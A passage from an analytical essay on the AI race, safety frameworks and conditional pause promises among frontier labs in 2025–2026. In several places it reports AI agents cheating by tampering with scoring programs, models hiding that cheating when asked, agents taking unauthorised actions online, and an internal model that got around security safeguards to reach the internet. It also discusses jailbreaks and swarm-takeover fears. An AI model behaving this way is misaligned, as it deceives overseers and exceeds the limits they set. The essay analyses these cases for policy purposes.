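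Grace also compares the situation to several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may contain treasure or hostile soldiers, and nobody has looked inside. Other cities doing this isn't a good reason to pull the biggest horse into your own. Grace thinks this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, and both justifications depend on racing being in the racer's interest.

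Even if she is right that the race is foolish, a careful lab is still in danger from a rival that races by mistake. If the soldiers in a neighbour's horse would go on to attack every city, that neighbour is just as dangerous as one who has calculated correctly. But the lab can try to persuade the mistaken rival to stop, because the rival would be better off stopping, which would not be true in a real prisoner's dilemma.

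Others reply that racing makes sense in some circumstances. A reader of Grace's blog, world spirit sock puppet, thought very powerful recursive self-improvement might create a true race. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks. He also allows that if someone learned how to align AI, people would want the companies that cared about alignment to reach the dangerous level first. When he wrote, he thought nobody knew how, so this did not yet give anyone a reason to race.

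Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the fullest case that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They write mainly about countries, and they start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then change one at a time. The last column below is calculated from their payoffs and gives the probability that a rival will hold back above which holding back is the better choice:

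| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | One third |

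In the second row, a race is worth less because several dangers would remain even if every AI did what its owners wanted. The owners might use it to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war to stop them, or people might hand over control bit by bit because doing so helped them compete. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

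In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. That might require a lead of many AI generations, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the winner's models or attacking its data centres. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not impose its will.

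Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude after this step that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with their numbers a country still does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. The case for holding back therefore depends on the last row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could also share safety research and verify each other's promises. A sceptic can object that two countries may both hold back without doing either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but the order doesn't determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If racing alone were worth 4.9 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the necessary probability would rise from 33% to 91%.

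They consider the objection that if a rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will come regardless, and holding back only adds the risk of being dominated. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that each country's restraint makes the other less likely to. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race, though racing would then score higher under their final payoffs, by 1 to 0. They acknowledge that some outcomes of a race, such as extinction, might be much worse than losing to a rival. If a race were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, as in Grace's story if the horses are full of soldiers.

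Much depends on whether China would race if America didn't. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz notes that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage, and warns that following its advice might cause the race it was meant to win. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Chinese labs still publish such models. But by the end of 2026 the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and its Treasury Secretary had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Officials in Beijing could reasonably treat both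 as evidence that they are in a race.

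## Whether a careful lab makes the others more careful

If one lab's haste can make its rivals hurry, its care might make them more careful. Premise 4 depends heavily on this. By the break-even formula, a lab with only a modest chance of arriving first does much of its good through s, the amount by which its example lowers its rivals' risk. Amodei's race to the top is a theory of how that happens. Its opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies drop slow or expensive precautions because their competitors have. Both can happen at once. For example, a lab might copy a rival's filter for questions about bioweapons but test its models for fewer weeks to match that rival's release date.

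### How an example might spread

Amodei describes several ways good practices can spread. Other companies can adopt published safety methods with less effort than it takes to invent them. Good practices attract talented staff, so rivals have to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of a model's risks help people outside the industry oversee it.

He gives the most detail about recruitment. He writes that when a few recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

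This is plausible, since few people can do the work and labs compete fiercely for them. But Amodei refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The other company would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

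Hiring from rivals can also make them less careful. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid more such departures, but it had also lost someone who argued for caution internally. Carlsmith's worry that Anthropic employs too large a share of safety researchers applies here.

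Customers mostly pay for safety that protects them. A business that lets an AI agent work in its systems doesn't want the agent to cheat or to obey instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. Safeguards against bioweapons protect everyone else, and can annoy customers by blocking harmless questions about biology. Customer demand should therefore spread safeguards against cheating and hidden instructions sooner than safeguards against bioweapons.

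A company with successful products can show lawmakers that a precaution is affordable, and they can then require it of every company. In November 2026, Amodei proposed American legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs, and he said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's earlier proposals because all of them would benefit Anthropic, which wanted the government to require tests that Anthropic already ran. Karpf also doubted that outside evaluators could restrain a company without the force of law. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the lab's staff earn is likely to apply for a job there eventually.

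Anthropic's self-interest does not by itself make the proposals bad. A rule that burdens Anthropic less than its rivals is still worth having if it makes them all safer. Karpf's point about enforcement is harder to answer, and Amodei partly concedes it by calling for legislation. But if a careful lab influences others mostly through laws, supporters of premise 4 have to show that lawmakers needed a frontier lab to persuade them and could not have learned the same things from academics or independent evaluators.

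Labs can also help one another directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing can catch dangers that a single lab would overlook, but that labs may avoid it for fear of breaking competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, but has published very little about how the agreement works. OpenAI would have had less reason to swap tests with a lab whose models were years behind. This supports the view that a lab must be near the frontier to have influence, but not that it must lead.

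### The spread of safety frameworks

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which labs explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, described tests to detect them, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

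| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit, held six weeks later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The summit had ended about six weeks earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sixteen companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul four days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | The Seoul deadline fell that month, at a summit in Paris |

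OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had much the same design as Anthropic's, with thresholds, tests and matching safeguards. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Within 17 months, governments expected the whole industry to have policies roughly like Anthropic's.

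The dates fit government pressure at least as well as imitation. Before its 2023 summit, Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its framework in the week before the Seoul summit, and four more companies released theirs within days of the deadline. Companies that were only following Anthropic could have done so at any time in the previous year. OpenAI is a better case for imitation, since it had no deadline when it released its policy in December 2023. But it had announced in October, just before the British summit, that it was working on such a policy.

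The labs may also have drawn on a common source. The evaluation group now called METR had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and published its own explanation of them a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Without Anthropic, METR might have persuaded OpenAI to go first. Or no company might have agreed, and governments might have thought the idea impractical. If governments asked for frameworks because Anthropic had shown that a lab could write one, then its example contributed to the government pressure on other labs. A company could also have been responding to both a rival and its government at the same time.

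Example and pressure did not persuade every company. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still recommending that both publish a full framework. The index compares nine AI companies and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Having a framework doesn't guarantee much either. xAI has one, but the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

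### How the frameworks weakened

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

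Anthropic had written such a clause before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it added a note to its own policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. This is the replaceability argument. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

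Each clause is reasonable for one lab, because its safeguards prevent less harm if a rival has already given terrorists a capable assistant. But when several labs have such clauses, the most careless lab can loosen the obligations of all the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the offender is a weak limit if the offender has hardly any safeguards.

Competition seems able to weaken the labs' promises together about as readily as example strengthened them. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks generally. The same four companies had once banned military uses of their models but had reversed those bans since 2024. Anthropic did keep some limits. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked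 to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that it lost a Pentagon contract in February 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted use.

### Whether the careful labs are more careful

A lab can weaken a promise without weakening its practice, so it helps to look at what the labs do. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Two other groups tested the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. This is a reusable trick that gets a model to answer more than three quarters of harmful requests on a subject such as chemical weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores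 them.

| Company | Index score (out of 4.3) | Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 | Cheating rate, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | None found; probably over $14,000 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | None found; probably over $14,000 | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Under $300 | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 | 50.9% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 models and Grok 4.7. The rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates can also differ a lot between models from the same company. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

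Anthropic is clearly more careful than xAI by all three measures, but it is hard to say that it is more careful than OpenAI. It leads OpenAI by 0.38 points on the index, a little less than the difference between a C+ and a B−, and its agents cheated more often than OpenAI's best ones. Both companies got a D+ on the index's measure of existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

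If Anthropic disappeared, OpenAI and Google would probably lead, not xAI, so the gap between Anthropic and its likely replacement is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst labs. Defenders of Anthropic can reply that OpenAI is as careful as it is partly because of Anthropic. That may be true, but it weakens premise 3. The more careful a lab makes its rivals, the less reason it has to fear being replaced by them, unless they would become careless again once it had gone.

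FAR.AI found that every weakness in the models it tested had a known defence, publicly described and already in use at another developer. OpenAI's safeguards were as strong as Anthropic's, but Google and xAI had not made full use of the published defences. Publishing a method is evidently not enough to get a rich competitor to adopt it. But Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions from strangers, according to Faisal. Customers want that protection for themselves, so the pattern is roughly consistent with customers having more influence than published papers.

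If rivals were catching up with the most careful lab, their grades should be rising. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta got a better grade. Grades fell for OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and stayed the same for the other three, including Anthropic. The comparison covers only seven months, and the reviewers may have become stricter. Companies also earn credit on the index for publishing, so labs that are open about their risks have an advantage over those that are careful but say less about it.

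Wealth could explain some of the ranking. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he did not know whether the top three were good at safety because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it the longest. xAI is American and well funded, so neither nationality nor wealth can be the whole explanation.

Even the better labs' models misbehave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation, in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

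### Two races at once

Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field, and writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes. Mowshowitz describes the result as two races. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and its rivals join both. This might be a good trade if the best safety practices were good enough. Mowshowitz thinks they are still woefully inadequate, and that labs which copied Anthropic perfectly would therefore sooner build a system that none of them could control.

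The two men disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough, and he asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems. The D+ for existential safety and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet suggest that Mowshowitz is right about the "top" as it is now, though it could improve.

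On the invented numbers used earlier, a lab that brings powerful AI forward by three to five months, and does good only through its example, would have to lower the risk its rivals pose by roughly two to four percentage points to break even. Published safeguards could plausibly do that if the danger came from terrorists misusing a chatbot, but it is much less clear that today's safeguards would do it if the danger were an AI with aims of its own.

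An older version of the charge concerns what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Several of them worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, and on the "scaling laws," which showed that such models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Critics argue that this work showed every technology company where to spend its money, and that the same people then founded another competitor. They see a consistent pattern of speeding up AI while expressing concern about it.

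Defenders reply that others would soon have found the scaling laws, and that it was better for the public to see capable models early, while they were still fairly harmless. Some also think the world is safer with worried people at the frontier, even if GPT-3 itself did nothing for safety. The first reply relies on premise 2 to excuse the acceleration, so it can't also count as evidence that careful people changed anything. The point about early warning is better, but it is a reason to show the public what models can do, not to make them more capable.

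Anthropic did once try to limit how much it accelerated AI development. It held back its first Claude model, and said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that would speed up progress in capabilities. By November 2026 it had the top-ranked public model. Amodei points to the revenue and lead that Anthropic has sacrificed. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

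Amodei also concedes, in a note to the essay, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If a lab in second or joint first place keeps most of its influence and speeds up the field less, it should prefer that position. Nobody seems to have estimated how much influence Anthropic would lose by being a few months behind.

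### Telling influence from coincidence

Safety frameworks will become weaker evidence that one lab influences another. California already requires large developers to publish them, and European law imposes similar duties, so a company that writes one may only be obeying the law. Practices that no government has asked for are better evidence. If rivals adopt those soon after Anthropic does, and seldom before, its example is probably part of the reason.

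Comparisons between companies could show which mechanism matters. If competition for staff spreads good practices, it should affect labs that recruit from the same pool as Anthropic much more than labs in Hangzhou or Paris. The index partly fits this pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank just below Anthropic, and the Chinese companies and Mistral rank far lower. But xAI hires from the same pool as Anthropic and ranks seventh out of nine.

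Private records would be better evidence. Founders' emails in the Musk trial revealed a lot about their reasons, and a rival's messages might show that it adopted a safeguard after losing three candidates to Anthropic, or after a call from a regulator. Anthropic could also keep a dated list of the practices its recruits mention and let an outsider check what the other companies did next. It could also choose at random which of several minor practices to publicise first, and see whether rivals adopted those sooner.

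Retreats from safety commitments are also evidence, because if labs copy each other's good examples, we should expect them to copy the bad ones too. The record so far is ambiguous. Anthropic's note about careless rivals came before the similar clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is consistent with copying. But both of those companies had already loosened their frameworks by the time Anthropic made its pause conditional on its competitors in 2026, which looks more like a response to pressure on all three.

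## Promises to slow down if others do

A lab that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would build it anyway has no reason to continue once they stop. Anyone who sincerely believes the replaceability argument should therefore welcome a promise to slow or stop if rivals verifiably do the same. Making this promise puts a lab at little disadvantage, since it doesn't have to slow down until its rivals do. A lab that refuses presumably has some other reason for building, such as profit.

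Few lab leaders, however, justify building AI only by pointing to rivals. Amodei calls a complete stop undesirable partly because AI will bring great benefits, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered to slow down if others do, which is less than offering to stop. But most of AI's benefits would still be valuable if they arrived a year late, so these other reasons for building it are a weak excuse for refusing to slow down.

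A workable promise needs a trigger, an event that obliges the lab to slow down. If two labs each promise only to slow down if the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promise, because each is waiting for the other to start. Someone also has to verify that the others have slowed down, or a lab that keeps its word could lose its lead to one that cheats. Enough competitors have to take part that those who refuse can't quickly build the same thing. Rivals that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so they may need a government's permission.

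### OpenAI's 2018 Charter

OpenAI made an early, related promise in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

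Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful lab that is ahead of it, whereas under conditional restraint a lab slows down if its competitors do. Both follow from the replaceability argument. If premise 3 is false, and the lab most likely to take OpenAI's place is just as careful, "better us than them" gives OpenAI no reason to race it.

The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. A lab in what Tan calls the saviour's trap is convinced that it is safer than the others, so it would never find a rival that qualified. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has never applied the clause, although by late 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked public model and a slightly better grade than OpenAI on the *AI Safety Index*.

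### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, its promise to pause did not depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. In 2024 it added a note with a much broader exception, for cases where rivals pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

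Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk of their helping someone make a weapon was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies ended. Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on evidence like this, especially when the US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety.

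Anthropic also thought that the safeguards its policy required for the most capable models might be beyond what a single company could provide. RAND had said that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

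None of this is the replaceability argument. Vague thresholds would be just as much of a problem for a company with no competitors, and a lab that can't protect a dangerous model from spies can still decline to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came closer to the argument when he told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company likewise argues in its new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

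The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to publish safety goals and grade itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also plans to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic said broadly that it would delay a dangerous model if it was well ahead of them, but did not promise to hold back without such a lead. This fits the replaceability argument, since a lab with a long lead can wait for a while before anyone replaces it. Version 3.1, a revision in April, made it explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not require it to.

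Critics called the change a broken promise. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one just as its models were approaching the levels at which it might have applied. By then, people may have joined the company or trusted it because of the promise. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly, before it reached the higher levels, and had always planned to revise it. That is a fair answer to a charge of cheating, but rivals still have little reason to slow down in reliance on a promise that a company can rewrite before it applies.

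### From the July letter to the Accord

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories that month, slightly fewer than Fortune did. The signatories asked for help with verification and coordination, which their employers could not easily provide alone. Their request did not depend on any one lab slowing down first.

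In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave its own reasons for caution. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

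OpenAI therefore slowed down without waiting for anyone else, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". It is hard to judge from outside how much the slowdown hurt the company. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Such a company may lose less by pausing a training run, since it can use some of the chips to serve customers. Altman had also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

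In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI models had begun to speed up work on their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought labs could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two by slowing down before models reached critical levels, and used that time for alignment.

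Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside each lab. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Without such access, a rival would have to rely on a lab's own account of what it was training.

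Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed as well. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepts that the shift towards safety will have a cost but says it will be worth it. Some other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

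These endorsements weaken the defence of racing that Carlsmith reported, which is that some competitors would keep racing regardless. A promise to slow down if others do is useless with such rivals, because they would never meet the condition. After 12 September, the heads of the four biggest labs were all on record as wanting to go more slowly, so each had more reason to think that such an offer might succeed.

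David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also point out that in theory the labs could slow down at any time. But they describe competition, the White House's desire to keep its edge over China, and preparations by Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public as pressures against slowing down. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Sacks was right that no lab needs permission to change its own pace, but labs may need it to set a joint limit.

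On 29 September, the companies and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry, but it did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Auditors cannot check whether a lab is keeping to an agreed pace until a pace has been agreed.

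In October, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The Information predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

### The November test

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model's files. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

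The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, and that the company will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by then. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved over 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work such as alignment.

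Amodei also announced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI already helps its developers with smaller tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so he wanted a principled place to draw a line. For legislation, he suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

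Anthropic's delay nearly provides the missing test of whether the race is self-fulfilling. If premise 2 holds in its strong form, other developers will use the time to overtake Anthropic, and the field will move as fast as before. In Gan's model, by contrast, a single lab that slowed to the pace set by the common rule achieved a little over a quarter of what the rule would achieve.

Later the same day, OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make.

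They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Outsiders could calculate it on text that no lab had seen, which makes it attractive as a trigger. But a model that predicts text better is not necessarily better at hacking or more likely to deceive people. Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not specify where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

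By early December, no other frontier lab seems to have matched Anthropic's six weeks or its 14 days. It is much too soon to conclude that none will. Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun, so nothing its rivals did in November could be a response to it. OpenAI's proposal probably wasn't a response either, because Pachocki had suggested the idea a week earlier. The first real evidence will come when the other labs decide whether to postpone their next training runs.

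The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors, who want the labs to keep pace with their rivals. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay. On the morning of the announcement, the shares were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but investors did not visibly punish the company for slowing down.

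### Whether 14 days is enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. In September he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei's plan was to slow down to 50 km/h, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he decided that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50, as he explains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond anyone's control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain humanity only 84 days.

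Even this figure overstates the delay, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. METR, which Anthropic agreed to admit in October, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic used no AI for 14 days, it would still make about a week's worth of its usual progress, so the wait would delay it by only about a week. In practice the delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its previous models, so six waits would delay it by less than six weeks.

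Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months by Häggström's way of counting. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, but Anthropic's rule provides less than a quarter of that time.

Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He thinks even a short wait is useful because it prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström's calculation also leaves out Anthropic's other measures. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is taking several costly steps at once, including moving researchers to safety work. That move could matter more than either delay if the researchers stay in their new jobs.

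Amodei would like every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, but is unwilling to wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will too. Häggström's more basic objection is to this condition. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against SURA in an essay that Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised.

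Häggström's principle requires a lab to stop only if stopping would give the world more time or a better chance of survival, and defenders of premises 2 and 3 deny that it would. Their denial is more plausible for a permanent stop than for a longer wait. On METR's figure, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back by at most about a month of progress, less than the six weeks it has just given up voluntarily. It could apparently wait once and stay at the frontier, though waiting after every new model would be harder to sustain alone.

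None of the promises so far has everything that conditional restraint needs:

| Promise | What triggers it | Who checks | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival gets close to AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Anthropic is well ahead and sees serious danger | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Not yet defined | Evaluators inside each lab | Labs in democracies, then other countries |
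| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing that limits speed | Outside auditors | Six American companies |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Each new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic, with METR's evaluators inside | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | A capability score, not yet set | Nobody named | Every frontier lab |

The promises with a usable trigger bind only the company that made them. Plans that would bind several companies don't yet have a usable trigger, and the companies would have to negotiate to agree on one, which raises a legal problem.

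### Antitrust law

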